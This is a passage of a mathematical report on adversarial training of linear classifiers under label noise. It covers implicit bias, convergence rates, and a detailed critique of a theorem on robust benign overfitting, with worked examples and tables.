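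This equality is exact for every ε below γ and every training set, with or without wrong labels, but it requires the boundary to pass through the origin. With a bias term, the attacker can alter the inputs but not the constant coordinate, so the attack reduces the unnormalized margin by ε‖w‖, while gradient descent controls the length of the vector that also includes the bias. These two lengths are not proportional, so the limit can change.

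For any other norm, ‖w‖_q varies among unit vectors, and the attack pushes training towards directions with a small ‖w‖_q. Li and colleagues show that the limit also minimises ‖w‖_2 + κ‖w‖_q subject to w·z_i ≥ 1 for every i, where κ depends on ε and on the data. If the attack can change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount, the added term is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to concentrate weight on a few coordinates. The term instead depends on the largest absolute weight when the attack's total change is limited, and this tends to spread weight out.

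One training point in two dimensions shows the effect. Let z = (2, 1), and let the attacker change each coordinate by up to 0.5. The first step from w = 0 adds a multiple of (2, 1). Both weights are then positive, so the worst change lowers both coordinates by 0.5, and every later step adds a multiple of (1.5, 0.5). The sum of these later steps grows without bound, so the direction of w converges to that of (1.5, 0.5).

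The constrained problem gives the same answer. Its solution is w = (0.6, 0.2), which scores 1.4 before the attack. The attacker removes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, leaving exactly 1. This w has length 0.632, while a vector along (2, 1) would need length 0.639 to meet the constraint.

With a Euclidean attack of radius 0.5, the first step is again along (2, 1). The worst change to the point is then in the direction opposite to w, so each later step adds a smaller multiple of (2, 1) and the direction of w never changes. The table compares these cases with an attack whose total change is at most 0.5. The last column gives the radius at which the attacker can move the point to the origin, where no classifier can fit it.

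| Attack of size 0.5 | Limiting direction | Angle to the first axis | Radius at which the fit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 26.6° | – |
| Euclidean | (2, 1) | 26.6° | 2.24 |
| Every coordinate | (1.5, 0.5) | 18.4° | 2 |
| Total change | (1.5, 1) | 33.7° | 3 |

As the coordinatewise attack grows, the direction turns until it reaches (1, 0) at ε = 1. It stays there until ε = 2, when the data can no longer be fit under the attack. Li and colleagues work through a similar case, with (10, 1) labelled +1 and (−10, −1) labelled −1. At ε = 0.5, the limit is (9.5, 0.5), which lies between the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin and the one with the largest coordinatewise margin, (1, 0). Training against an attack on every coordinate therefore doesn't always lead to the largest coordinatewise margin.

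The effect of such a turn on test error depends on the direction of μ. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that, in the regime where a robust fit exists, training against Euclidean attacks does not change standard accuracy on Gaussian mixtures, as the equality implies, while training against coordinatewise or total-change attacks lowers it.

### The norm that comes from the optimiser

In the constrained problem, the attacker determines ‖w‖_q and gradient descent determines ‖w‖_2. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) show this in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* by replacing gradient descent with steepest descent in another norm. With exponential loss and infinitesimal steps, training then reaches the classifier that is smallest in that norm among those satisfying the same robust constraints.

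The argument for Euclidean attacks therefore carries over whenever the optimiser's norm equals the attacker's dual norm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, is steepest descent in the norm that sums the absolute weights. When the attacker can change every coordinate by up to the attack radius, the robust and ordinary problems for coordinate descent have the same solutions up to scale. For z = (2, 1), coordinate descent selects the direction (1, 0) at every radius below 2, including zero.

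A mismatch between the norms can hurt robust generalisation. In simulations on Gaussian data, Tsilivis and colleagues found that gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well without an attack. With a coordinatewise attack in training and testing, gradient descent had the larger gap between robust training and test accuracy. Their error bounds favour coordinate descent when few coordinates determine the label, but favour a Euclidean penalty when many coordinates do and each input has few nonzero entries. These bounds assume that some linear rule labels every input correctly even under attack, so they do not cover label noise.

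### Where interpolation gives way to regularisation

All of this requires a classifier that fits every example under attack. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi call a training set robustly separable if such a classifier exists. In their equivalent form of the condition, some w with ‖w‖_q at most 1/ε must give every example a score above 1, so a stronger attacker lowers the limit on the norm. Let γ_p be the largest p-norm distance that any linear classifier can keep between its boundary and the nearest training point, with every point on the side of its label. The data are robustly separable exactly when ε is below γ_p. For p = 2, γ_p is the ordinary margin γ.

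The attack term in the exponential loss is the same for every example, so it factors out:

L_ε(w) = exp(ε‖w‖_q) · L_0(w),

where L_0 is the ordinary training loss. Scale up a direction whose boundary is at distance m from the nearest training point. L_0 then falls like exp(−m‖w‖_q), while the attack factor grows like exp(ε‖w‖_q). If some direction has m above ε, the product goes to zero along it. The loss has no finite minimiser in that case, because it is positive everywhere but comes arbitrarily close to zero.

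If ε exceeds γ_p, every w leaves some example with a score of at most γ_p‖w‖_q, so

L_ε(w) ≥ (1/n) exp((ε − γ_p)‖w‖_q).

The loss now grows in every direction and has a finite minimiser. Li and colleagues prove that this minimiser also minimises the ordinary loss plus a regularisation penalty, L_0(w) + λ‖w‖_q, for a suitable λ. Setting both gradients to zero shows that λ is ε times the ordinary loss at the minimiser. At least one example fails under attack at this minimiser.

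A classifier that fails on some attacked examples may still fit all the unaltered ones, including those with wrong labels. Once ε reaches the p-norm of the average labelled input, the minimiser is w = 0, so training learns nothing. Geometrically, the attacker's ball touches the convex hull at radius γ_p and contains the average at this larger radius.

These two radii nearly coincide in the running example. Under Euclidean attacks and the idealised geometry, interpolation under attack is possible up to a radius of about 104.7, the training margin, and training returns w = 0 at about 105.0 and above. Between these radii, the minimiser still fits every label on the unaltered training points, including the ten wrong ones. So no Euclidean radius makes adversarial training reject the wrong labels and still learn something. At test time, an attacker with a radius of only 40 can reduce every classifier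 to guessing.

### How fast the direction settles

Both kinds of training approach their limits slowly because each gradient step is proportional to the loss, which is shrinking toward zero. In ordinary training, the loss falls roughly like 1/t after t steps. It is also of order exp(−γ‖w‖), so ‖w‖ grows only like (log t)/γ. The part of w perpendicular to the limit stays bounded. The directional error, one minus the cosine of the angle between w and the limit, is guaranteed to shrink at least about as fast as 1/log t.

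A Euclidean attack changes the exponent to −(γ − ε)‖w‖, so ‖w‖ grows like (log t)/(γ − ε). The closer ε is to the margin, the longer the losses stay large and the faster w grows. Li and colleagues therefore choose the radius according to the number of steps. If training lasts T steps and γ − ε is of order 1/√T, the directional error falls to order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/log T. The loss on the unaltered examples falls roughly like exp(−√T), with a logarithmic correction in the exponent, instead of 1/T.

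Choosing such a radius requires knowing γ to within about 1/√T before training. In practice, the expected attack determines ε, and for a fixed ε the argument improves the logarithmic rate only by a factor of (γ − ε)/γ. In the running example, that factor would be 0.62 for a radius of 40.

Li and colleagues tested the speed-up on four training points in the plane, with a radius of 0.95γ and 25,000 steps. Adversarial training approached the maximum-margin direction much faster than ordinary training. They also trained networks with one hidden layer on images of handwritten 2s and 9s. Adversarial training fitted the unaltered images sooner than ordinary training did, although the advantage shrank in wider networks.

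For norms other than the Euclidean one, they prove only a directional error of order (log n)/(log t). For attacks with a limit on the change to each coordinate or on the total change, they use a smooth approximation of the attack in the proof because the dual norms have corners. In a small experiment, attacks with p = 1,000 and p = ∞ gave nearly the same results.

Charles and colleagues considered a less demanding goal than convergence, a margin of at least ε on the training set. At that margin, every training example withstands the attack. For logistic loss and Euclidean attacks, they show that the robust training loss after t steps is at most a multiple of (log t)²/t. Any example that fails under attack contributes at least (ln 2)/n to the average loss, so once the loss is below that value, no example fails. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in n and 1/(γ − ε).

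Ordinary training can take exponentially longer. Suppose the only training point is z = (1, 0) and training starts at w = (0, c). The second weight never changes, because the point's second coordinate is zero, while the first grows like log t. Reaching a margin of ε, where the maximum is 1, takes about exp(cε/√(1 − ε²)) steps. Charles and colleagues give the exponent as c/(1 − ε), which is larger than this calculation allows, but the time is exponential in c either way. Adversarial training subtracts a multiple of w/‖w‖ at each step, which shrinks the second weight.

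This example depends on the bad starting point. From w = 0, ordinary training would reach the right direction after one step. In the running example, the alignment also changes little after the first step, from 12.2 to 11.6 in the limit.

Altered examples alone do not guarantee fast progress. Charles and colleagues also analysed a version of adversarial training that adds the altered examples to the training set in every round and then picks any classifier that fits all the examples collected so far. Even with two training points, this version needs, in the worst case, a number of rounds exponential in d to reach a given margin.

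### No protection against wrong labels

Below the threshold γ_p, adversarial training in any norm does not stop a classifier from memorising wrong labels. The classifier must give the wrong label to the mislabelled input and to every permitted alteration of it, which is a stricter requirement than ordinary interpolation. It can do so because, in high dimension, a small alteration does not undo a memorised label. In the running example, moving a mislabelled input across the boundary would take an alteration of about 105.

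With Euclidean attacks of any radius below the margin, adversarial training converges to the same classifier as standard training. The ten wrong labels therefore influence it just as much, the alignment stays at 11.6, and standard and robust test risk are unchanged. Perfect robust training accuracy is poor evidence of robustness on new inputs. In the running example, no attack of radius 100 changes the classifier's prediction on a training point, but attacks of radius 20 make it misclassify nearly every new input.

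Chen and colleagues mention a seemingly contrary result by Sanyal and others, that under certain conditions adversarially robust classifiers cannot overfit noisy labels. Fitting noisy labels would conflict with robustness if correctly labelled inputs lay within reach of mislabelled ones. In the running example, however, two inputs are typically about 1,414 apart, and the training set remains robustly separable even with all its wrong labels.

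Replacing interpolation with an explicit penalty may not help either, at least in the related problem of linear regression. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) treats ridge regression as a variant of adversarial training. It finds that when overfitting is benign for standard risk, no ridge penalty makes both the standard and adversarial risks small. In regression, however, an attacker gains from every shift in the output, while in classification a shift does harm only if it changes the sign of the score. A classifier with enough alignment can therefore fit the wrong labels and still withstand an attack.

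## Euclidean attacks of bounded size: the theorem of Chen, Cao and Gu

Whether a classifier that has fitted wrong labels withstands attacks on new inputs depends mostly on its alignment with μ. Chen and colleagues proved a lower bound on this alignment for adversarially trained classifiers and used it to bound the standard and robust risks. Their theorem covers p-norm attacks for every finite p, but its bounds are strongest when p is at most 2. The dual exponent q is then at least 2, so ‖w‖_q is at most ‖w‖_2, and an attack of radius ε shifts the rescaled score by at most ε. For larger p, the shift can grow with d, and the bound on robust risk is weaker.

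### The assumptions and the bounds

The inputs come from the two-cloud mixture. The noise coordinates are independent and sub-Gaussian with a fixed bound on their tails, and their variances sum to at least a constant fraction of d. Training uses gradient descent on the exponential loss of the attacked examples, starting from w = 0 with small steps.

The radius ε must be at most a constant R, and it must be below the margin γ_p so that the training set is robustly separable. When p is at most 2, the other conditions guarantee that ε is below γ_p. The p-norm of an alteration is at least its Euclidean length for these p, so γ_p is at least the ordinary margin, which is at least of order √(d/n). This exceeds any fixed radius because d is much larger than n².

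Six more conditions share a failure probability δ and a constant C, which has to be large enough. The last column of the table gives the largest C for which the running example meets each condition, with δ = 0.05 and a Euclidean attack of radius 1.

| Condition | What it ensures | Largest C in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n ≥ C log(1/δ) | The share of wrong labels in the sample is close to η | 33 |
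| ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ) | Every training input lies on the expected side along μ | 210 |
| d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ) | The noise of the other examples cannot outweigh an example's own noise | 13 |
| d ≥ Cn‖μ‖² | The signal shared with other examples cannot outweigh it either | 6 |
| η < 1/C | Mislabelled examples contribute little to the total loss | 10 |
| ‖μ‖² ≥ Cε‖μ‖_q | The attack does not cancel the pull towards μ | 40 |

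With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the classifier after a sufficiently large number t of steps then satisfies

standard risk ≤ η + exp(−C′A_t²),
robust risk ≤ η + exp(−C′(A_t − ε)²),

where

A_t = (‖μ‖² − 4ε‖μ‖_q) / ((C″ + ε)√d) − C‴‖μ‖ log n / log t,

and C′, C″ and C‴ are further constants. In the proof, A_t is a lower bound on the alignment after t steps. As t grows, the last term vanishes and A_t rises to

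A = (‖μ‖² − 4ε‖μ‖_q) / ((C″ + ε)√d).

At ε = 0, this limit gives the same bound that Chatterji and Long proved for ordinary training.

The robust bound holds only when A_t exceeds ε, which the listed conditions do not guarantee. If n, ε and ‖μ‖ stay fixed while d grows, all the conditions can hold, but A tends to zero. The formula then gives η + exp(−C′ε²), which would mean that a stronger attack causes fewer errors. In fact, the alignment also tends to zero, and for Gaussian noise and a Euclidean attack the robust risk approaches Φ(ε), which is above one half.

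### How fast the signal has to grow

Now let ‖μ‖ grow like d^r, with n, δ and ε fixed. For p at most 2, ‖μ‖_q is at most ‖μ‖, so the attack subtracts at most a term of order d^r from a numerator of order d^(2r). After dividing by √d, A grows like d^(2r − 1/2), which is unbounded exactly when r is above 1/4. In that case, subtracting a constant ε makes no difference in the limit, so the standard and robust risks both converge to η.

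The condition d ≥ Cn‖μ‖² requires r ≤ 1/2, with a small enough constant factor when r = 1/2. The theorem therefore gives robust benign overfitting for 1/4 < r ≤ 1/2. The trained classifier gives every training example its recorded label, even under attack, and still makes almost no avoidable errors on attacked new examples.

Convergence is slow near the lower end of this range. At r = 0.3, A grows like d^0.1, so raising d from a million to ten billion multiplies A by only 2.5. At r = 0.4, the same increase multiplies A by 16.

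### The proof, from training data to alignment

The proof follows the structure of Chatterji and Long's proof, with the attacker's contribution added to each update. As before, z_i is a training input multiplied by its recorded label, ℓ_i is its loss under attack, and v is the attacker's best move of size 1. Each step adds to w the step size times the average of ℓ_i(z_i − εv). Let S_t be the sum, over the first t steps, of the step size times the average loss under attack. The proof shows that the length of w is at most one multiple of S_t and that μ·w is at least another multiple of S_t. The alignment is μ·w divided by the length of w, so S_t cancels from the resulting lower bound on the alignment.

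**Near-orthogonal data.** All the randomness of the training set enters at the start. With high probability, for a constant c₀ above 1 and an arbitrarily small constant c₁,

- every ‖z_i‖² lies between d/c₀ and c₀d;
- every inner product of two different examples has size at most c₀(‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ)));
- μ·z_i is within ‖μ‖²/2 of ‖μ‖² if the label is right, and within ‖μ‖²/2 of −‖μ‖² if it is wrong;
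- at most a fraction η + c₁ of the labels are wrong.

In the running example, the signal contributes 1,600 or −1,600 to the inner product of two examples, and the noise contributes about 1,000 in either direction. The products μ·z_i are about 1,600 or −1,600, with a standard deviation of 40. Given these four facts, the rest of the argument about training is deterministic.

Chen and colleagues show that the average loss under attack is at most 2 after the first step. They then use two results from Li and colleagues, that the loss falls at every later step and that the direction of w converges to the robust maximum-margin classifier. Those results assume inputs of length at most 1, so Chen and colleagues divide the inputs and the radius by √(c₀d) and rescale the step size to match.

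The falling loss keeps each update small, which the comparison of losses below requires. The theorem requires tiny steps to guarantee a falling loss for general p. For a Euclidean attack of radius 1 in the running example, its formula makes every later step roughly ten billion times smaller than the first. This restriction comes from covering many norms at once, since a separate theorem by Li and colleagues for Euclidean attacks guarantees a falling loss with later steps about a third the size of the first.

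**The length of w.** Each z_i has length at most √(c₀d). Chen and colleagues bound the Euclidean length of v by √d, which holds for every p. Adding up the lengths of all the updates gives

‖w‖ ≤ (√c₀ + ε)√d · S_t.

For p at most 2, this overstates the attack's contribution. The vector v has p-norm 1, so its Euclidean length is at most 1, and the factor can be √(c₀d) + ε. At d = 1,000,000 and ε = 1, the attack adds 1 to a factor of about 1,000, whereas in the published bound it doubles the factor.

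**No example's loss dominates.** The next lemma shows that the ratio of the losses on any two attacked examples stays below 5c₀² throughout training. It extends the bound that Chatterji and Long used to limit the influence of mislabelled examples.

The common attack term ε‖w‖_q cancels from this ratio. With step size τ, one step changes log(ℓ_i/ℓ_j) by exactly

−(τ/n) Σ_k ℓ_k (z_k − εv)·(z_i − z_j).

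Most of this sum comes from ℓ_i‖z_i‖² − ℓ_j‖z_j‖², which is each example's effect on itself. If ℓ_i is many times larger than ℓ_j, this difference is positive and of order dℓ_i, so the ratio shrinks. The other n − 1 examples could offset this difference, but near-orthogonality limits their combined effect to the order of n(‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ))) times a typical loss. The two conditions on d keep the factor multiplying the loss smaller than d. If the ratio is still moderate, one small step cannot make it exceed the bound. All the ratios start at 1, so the bound holds by induction.

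The rest of the sum comes from the attack, and the published proof for this part does not match the theorem. Chen and colleagues bound |v·z_i| by √c₀·d, which is as large as an example's effect on itself. To keep the example's effect on itself dominant, they require in their supplement that ε be below a constant that is at most 1/(2c₀^1.5), which is less than one half because c₀ exceeds 1. But the theorem allows ε up to a "large enough" constant R.

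Even a small constant radius would not make the step valid as written. The attack's effect also accumulates over all n examples, which gives a term of order nεd, but a later line of the derivation drops the factor of d. With that factor restored, the argument would need ε to be below about 1/n.

For p at most 2, a sharper inequality repairs the proof. Hölder's inequality gives |v·z_i| ≤ ‖z_i‖_q, and since q is then at least 2, ‖z_i‖_q ≤ ‖z_i‖_2 ≤ √(c₀d). The accumulated attack term is therefore of order nε√d. Since d is at least Cn² log(n/δ), for any fixed radius a large enough C makes this term smaller than d. So the theorem's claim for a large constant R still holds for these norms.

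For a Euclidean attack, the attack term even helps, because subtracting εv from every training example reduces the difference between the two losses. The vector v points along w, so the example with the larger loss, which has the lower score, also has the smaller product with v.

**The pull towards μ.** The proof can now control the effect of the wrong labels on training. A correctly labelled example pushes μ·w up by at least ‖μ‖²/2 times its loss, and a mislabelled one pushes it down by at most 3‖μ‖²/2 times its loss. If mislabelled examples account for a fraction λ of the total loss, the net push per unit of loss is at least

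(1/2)(1 − λ)‖μ‖² − (3/2)λ‖μ‖² = (1/2 − 2λ)‖μ‖².

No loss is more than 5c₀² times another, so λ is at most 5c₀²(η + c₁). Chen and colleagues choose η small enough to make this bound at most 1/8, so the net push is at least ‖μ‖²/4.

The attacker also subtracts εv from every example. By Hölder's inequality this reduces the push by at most ε‖μ‖_q. Adding up all the steps gives

μ·w ≥ (‖μ‖²/4 − ε‖μ‖_q) · S_t.

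The condition ‖μ‖² ≥ Cε‖μ‖_q keeps the bracket positive. For a Euclidean attack, it says that ε is at most ‖μ‖/C.

Dividing this inequality by the bound on ‖w‖ gives the central result of the proof:

a ≥ (‖μ‖²/4 − ε‖μ‖_q) / ((√c₀ + ε)√d).

### The unnecessary dependence on training time

Both inequalities hold after every step, so dividing one by the other bounds the alignment at any t, without the term C‴‖μ‖ log n/log t. Chen and colleagues divide only after letting t go to infinity, then use the rate at which the direction of w approaches its limit to get a bound at finite t. The extra term comes only from that convergence rate.

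In the running example, ‖μ‖²/√d is 1.6. If C‴ were 1, bringing the extra term below that value would take about 10⁵⁰ steps. More generally, when ‖μ‖ grows like d^r with r below 1/2, the number of steps needed grows exponentially in a power of d.

The detour also contains a small error. Li and colleagues bound one minus the cosine of the angle between w and its limit by a multiple of log n/log t, but the proof uses the same rate for the distance between the corresponding unit vectors. That distance is the square root of twice the bounded quantity, so the term should contain a square root, which would make it larger still. The error doesn't affect the limiting bounds, and dividing the two inequalities directly avoids it at finite t.

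Chen and colleagues describe the risk as decreasing with the number of iterations, but strictly, only their upper bound on it decreases. In the running example, the alignment falls slightly after the first step.

### From alignment to robust risk

The last part of the proof bounds the probability that an attack succeeds on a new example. For p at most 2, an attack succeeds against the true class only if the noise lowers the rescaled score by more than a − ε. This noise is a weighted sum of independent sub-Gaussian variables, so when a exceeds ε, a Hoeffding-type inequality shows that the probability is at most exp(−c(a − ε)²).

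Chen and colleagues handle label noise in the test data by counting every mislabelled example as an error, which adds at most η to the risk. This loosens the bound only slightly, because no classifier can have a robust risk below η when labels are flipped independently. Any substantial looseness in the theorem must therefore come from the training part of the proof, where the alignment bound is far from the real alignment.

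### How loose the alignment bound is

In the running example, the theorem's lower bound on the alignment is below 0.4 without an attack and below 0.18 at ε = 1, whatever the exact value of c₀. The idealised formula for the maximum-margin classifier gives an alignment of 11.6 in both cases. At ε = 1, this formula implies an excess robust risk of about 10⁻²⁶, but the theorem gives no guarantee because its lower bound is smaller than ε.

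The example does not meet the theorem's conditions either. The proof requires 5c₀²η < 1/8 to keep the mislabelled share of the loss below 1/8, so η must be less than 1/40 and C must exceed 40. The example then meets only one of the six conditions in the table, ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ). The proof also does not cover the simulations of Chen and colleagues, which also use η = 0.1, above the 1/40 limit.

The limit on η arises because the bound on the ratio of losses is crude, not because training is actually sensitive to this many wrong labels. At the end of training in the running example, the ten mislabelled examples account for 12.2% of the total loss, just under 1/8.

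The constants also make the theorem useful only in very high dimensions. Even if C is only 40 and c₀ is only 1, with a hundred training examples and an attack of radius 1, the lower bound on the alignment can exceed ε only if d is above about one billion. The theorem therefore establishes a limit and how fast d and ‖μ‖ must grow to reach it, but it does not give useful error estimates for problems of ordinary size.

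### The missing factor of n

The rates are not sharp either. When the signal is weak, the square of the actual alignment is of order n‖μ‖⁴/d, while the theorem's exponent is of order ‖μ‖⁴/d. They differ because the theorem's proof uses the same loose bound on ‖w‖ as the proof of Chatterji and Long. The sharper standard bounds avoid this loose bound.

For fixed n, the missing factor is a constant, so the lower limit r = 1/4 is right. The factor matters when n grows with d. If d = n³ and the radius is constant, the theorem requires ‖μ‖ to grow faster than n^(3/4), but for Gaussian noise and Euclidean attacks, growth faster than n^(1/2) is enough. At ‖μ‖ = n^0.6, the theorem's lower bound on the alignment shrinks like n^(−0.3), while the actual alignment grows like n^0.2.

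### Signals stronger than the theorem allows

The upper limit r = 1/2 comes instead from the condition d ≥ Cn‖μ‖², which the proof uses to keep the ratio of losses bounded. A strong enough signal breaks this step, because the weight of a mislabelled example relative to a correctly labelled one then approaches (1 − η)/η, which grows without bound as the noise rate η approaches 0.

Robust benign overfitting still occurs beyond the limit. With n and the noise rate fixed, the ceiling on the alignment grows with d, so a constant attack radius becomes negligible compared with that ceiling. If ‖μ‖ is 10,000 in the running example, n‖μ‖² is ten thousand times d, far outside the theorem's range. The alignment is then 133, and a Euclidean attack of radius 1 has no noticeable effect.

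### What a constant radius leaves untested

For Euclidean attacks, a shorter argument gives a stronger result. Attacks smaller than the margin do not change the limit of training, so the limiting alignment does not depend on ε. The ε subtracted in the numerator of A and the ε added in its denominator are therefore artefacts of the proof when p = 2. One can instead take any lower bound on the alignment of the ordinary maximum-margin classifier and subtract ε once, to account for the attack on the new example.

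For Gaussian noise with a fixed noise rate, this argument also gives a necessary and sufficient condition. If ε is constant, a − ε grows without bound exactly when a does. So whenever the maximum-margin classifier overfits benignly without an attacker, it also does so against every Euclidean attack of fixed radius.

For p below 2, the theorem does more work, because the robust maximum-margin classifier can then differ from the ordinary one. The proof shows that the attacker cannot turn it far enough to destroy the alignment. With the sharper bound on the length of v, the guaranteed alignment for these norms is

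(‖μ‖²/4 − ε‖μ‖_q) / (√(c₀d) + ε),

so a constant radius has a negligible effect on it once ‖μ‖ is large.

Since ‖μ‖ grows like d^r, a constant ε becomes smaller relative to ‖μ‖ as the dimension grows, with the ratio ε/‖μ‖ falling like d^(−r). In the running example, an attack of radius 1 covers 2.5% of the distance from a class centre to the ideal boundary. If the attacker spreads it evenly, it changes each coordinate by 0.001, while the noise in that coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. The theorem shows that adversarially trained classifiers can memorise wrong labels and still resist attacks of constant radius. It does not cover an attacker whose radius remains a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖ as the dimension grows.

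## Euclidean attacks that grow with the signal: standard accuracy holds, robust accuracy fails

If the attacker's Euclidean radius ε is a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖, such as a quarter or a half, the attack grows as the two classes move apart. A classifier built with knowledge of μ could withstand it, because the best possible rule fails only when ε comes within a few units of ‖μ‖. The maximum-margin classifier fails much earlier, once ε reaches its alignment a, which is usually far smaller than ‖μ‖. Adversarial training does not help when the training set is robustly separable, because it converges to the same classifier.

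### The failure window

For a Euclidean attack, the shift b in the exact risk formula equals ε, so

robust risk = (1 − η)Φ(ε − a) + ηΦ(ε + a).

When a is large and ε is several units below it, the first term is close to zero and the second is close to η. When ε is several units above a, both values of Φ are close to 1, so the robust risk is too. The table shows this for the running example, where a is about 11.6 and the training margin γ is about 105.

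| Radius ε | Standard risk | Robust risk | Lowest possible robust risk | Smallest training distance left after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 11.6 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 93 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 85 |

At ε = 20, the classifier still gives every training example its recorded label, including the ten wrong ones, under every permitted alteration. On new data, its robust risk is within 10⁻¹⁶ of 1, so some permitted alteration almost always makes it err. The ideal rule's robust risk would be within 10⁻⁸⁰ of 0.1.

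Robust risk rises abruptly, from 0.11 at ε = 9.3 to 0.99 at ε = 13.8. The width of this transition does not depend on d, because a new input's distance from the boundary has a standard deviation of 1 in any dimension. As a and ‖μ‖ both grow, the width shrinks relative to each of them, and the transition approaches a sharp threshold at ε = a.

The gap between a and ‖μ‖ can widen even as overfitting becomes more benign. When n and η are fixed and ‖μ‖ grows like d^r, with r between 1/4 and 1/2 as in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, the alignment a grows like d^(2r − 1/2), which is slower than d^r. With r = 0.4, a grows like d^0.3 and ‖μ‖ like d^0.4. An attack that grows like d^0.35 lies between them, so the standard risk and the lowest possible robust risk both converge to η while the classifier's robust risk converges to 1. An attack of any fixed fraction of ‖μ‖, even one percent, has the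 same effect.

### Interpolation is not the main cause

In the running example, the memorised labels account for only a small part of this failure.

If all hundred labels were correct, the alignment would be 14.9, and an attack of radius 20 would still succeed almost always. A learner could recover the correct labels by leaving out each training example in turn and averaging the other 99 labelled inputs. Each average predicts the true class of the omitted example with an error probability far below one in a billion, so this would expose all ten wrong labels. Retraining on the corrected labels would raise the radius that the classifier withstands from about 11.6 to about 14.9, while the ideal rule withstands nearly 40.

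Estimating μ differently would not help either. Suppose all directions of μ are equally likely, its length is known, and all labels are correct. For Gaussian noise, the posterior distribution of μ is then symmetric around the average labelled input, so no w has a higher expected alignment than that average. A learner without prior knowledge of the direction therefore cannot expect an alignment above 14.9.

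Some linear classifiers can memorise the wrong labels and withstand the attack. We can construct one by starting again from the direction of μ and adjusting it along the noise of the ten mislabelled examples, this time until each lies 20 units past the boundary on the side of its recorded label. The alignment falls only from 40 to 39.3. In the idealised geometry, this classifier fits all hundred labels under attacks of radius 20, and its robust risk on new data is practically 0.1. Robust benign overfitting is therefore possible at this radius, but gradient descent does not find the classifier that achieves it.

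The earlier ceiling on the alignment of interpolating classifiers extends to those that interpolate under attack. For a unit vector w, the noise part of a mislabelled example's score must now be at least a + ε instead of a, so

a²/‖μ‖² + ηn(a + ε)²/d ≤ 1.

Withstanding the attack on new data requires a ≥ ε, and the two conditions together imply

ε ≤ ‖μ‖/√(1 + 4ηρ).

In the running example this limit is 38.8, so interpolation alone rules out robustness only in the last 1.2 units of the range up to 40, while the maximum-margin classifier is not robust in the last 28.

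### What the theorems prove

The training half of the claim has a short proof for Gaussian noise. Project all inputs onto the directions at right angles to μ. This removes the signal and leaves n independent Gaussian vectors in d − 1 dimensions. The smallest singular value of the matrix they form is at least √(d − 1) − √n − t, except with probability at most e^(−t²/2). For any labels whatever, some w then gives every example a score equal to its label and has length at most √n divided by that singular value. The training margin is therefore at least

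(√(d − 1) − √n − t)/√n.

With t = 10, the running example has a margin of at least 98, except with probability below 10⁻²¹. Its training set is therefore robustly separable at ε = 20 no matter which labels are wrong, and this does not require exact orthogonality.

The test half needs an upper bound on a, while the theorems on benign overfitting mostly supply lower bounds. For correct labels, the lower bound on standard risk by Cao and colleagues fills the gap. If d is at least a large multiple of n² and of n‖μ‖², and ‖μ‖ exceeds a constant, their bound says that with probability at least 1 − 1/n

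Φ(−a) ≥ C″ exp(−C′n‖μ‖⁴/d).

For positive a, Φ(−a) is at most half of e^(−a²/2), so a cannot be too large without contradicting this inequality. Taking logarithms and dividing by ‖μ‖² gives

(a/‖μ‖)² ≤ 2C′ρ + K/‖μ‖²,

where K depends only on C″. Now let ‖μ‖ grow faster than (d/n)^(1/4) but more slowly than √(d/n), and let ε be a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖ below one. The signal ratio ρ goes to zero, so a/‖μ‖ does too, and ε − a grows without bound. The robust risk therefore converges to 1, although the standard risk and the best robust risk converge to zero. Training still fits every example under attack, because the margin is of order √(d/n), which eventually exceeds any multiple of ‖μ‖.

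The other lower bound by Cao and colleagues, for signals well above √(d/n), shows only that a is at most a constant times ‖μ‖. This is too weak to prove that robust accuracy fails, and with correct labels it may not fail. In the idealised geometry, a approaches ‖μ‖ as the signal grows, so the window shrinks to zero relative to ‖μ‖.

For flipped labels, Hashimoto and colleagues proved bounds on a from both sides. They did not consider an attacker, but robust failure follows from their result. For Gaussian noise, a fixed noise rate, and d at least a large multiple of n², it implies that (‖μ‖/a)² lies between two constant multiples of

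1/ρ + 1 + ηρ.

This expression grows without bound as ρ goes to zero or infinity. In both limits, an attack whose size is any fixed fraction of ‖μ‖ eventually defeats the maximum-margin classifier. With wrong labels, a very strong signal therefore brings back the gap between standard and robust accuracy.

The constants in these theorems are unknown, so the theorems do not locate the threshold. The estimate that the running example fails near ε = 11.6 relies on the idealised calculation, as does any statement about what fraction of ‖μ‖ the classifier withstands when ρ is close to 1. That calculation is an approximation rather than a theorem, though it should be accurate here.

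### How far the training margin overstates robustness

Two further consequences follow from the idealised formulas. Both are this report's own derivations.

Since a = sγ, the radius withstood on new data is the training margin multiplied by

s = (1 − 2η)ρ/(1 + ρ).

In the running example this fraction is 0.11, so a margin of 105 protects new inputs only against attacks of size up to about 11.6. Even a very strong signal cannot raise the fraction above 1 − 2η, which is 0.8 when a tenth of the labels are wrong.

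A larger training margin can accompany lower robustness. Raising the dimension to 100 million while keeping n = 100 and ‖μ‖ = 40 increases the training margin from 105 to 1,000, because longer noise vectors are easier to memorise. But the alignment falls from 11.6 to 1.3, and the standard risk rises to 0.18.

The distances of a few fresh examples from the boundary, which can be measured without labels, would reveal the gap between the margin and the radius withstood, because they cluster around a and not around γ. These distances also give the radius withstood, because a successful attack has to move an input as far as the boundary.

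### The largest fraction of the signal

The other consequence compares a with ‖μ‖. Multiplying the earlier formula for 1/a² by ‖μ‖² gives

(‖μ‖/a)² = [1/ρ + 1 + k + kρ]/(1 − 2η)², where k = 4η(1 − η).

With correct labels, k is zero and the right side falls towards 1 as ρ grows. With wrong labels, 1/ρ falls while kρ rises, and their sum is smallest at ρ = 1/√k. Substituting this value shows that the classifier never withstands more than the fraction

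a/‖μ‖ ≤ (√(1 − η) − √η)/(√(1 − η) + √η)

of the signal length. This equals exactly one half at η = 0.1. The last column of the table gives the signal length that attains the maximum for the n and d of the running example.

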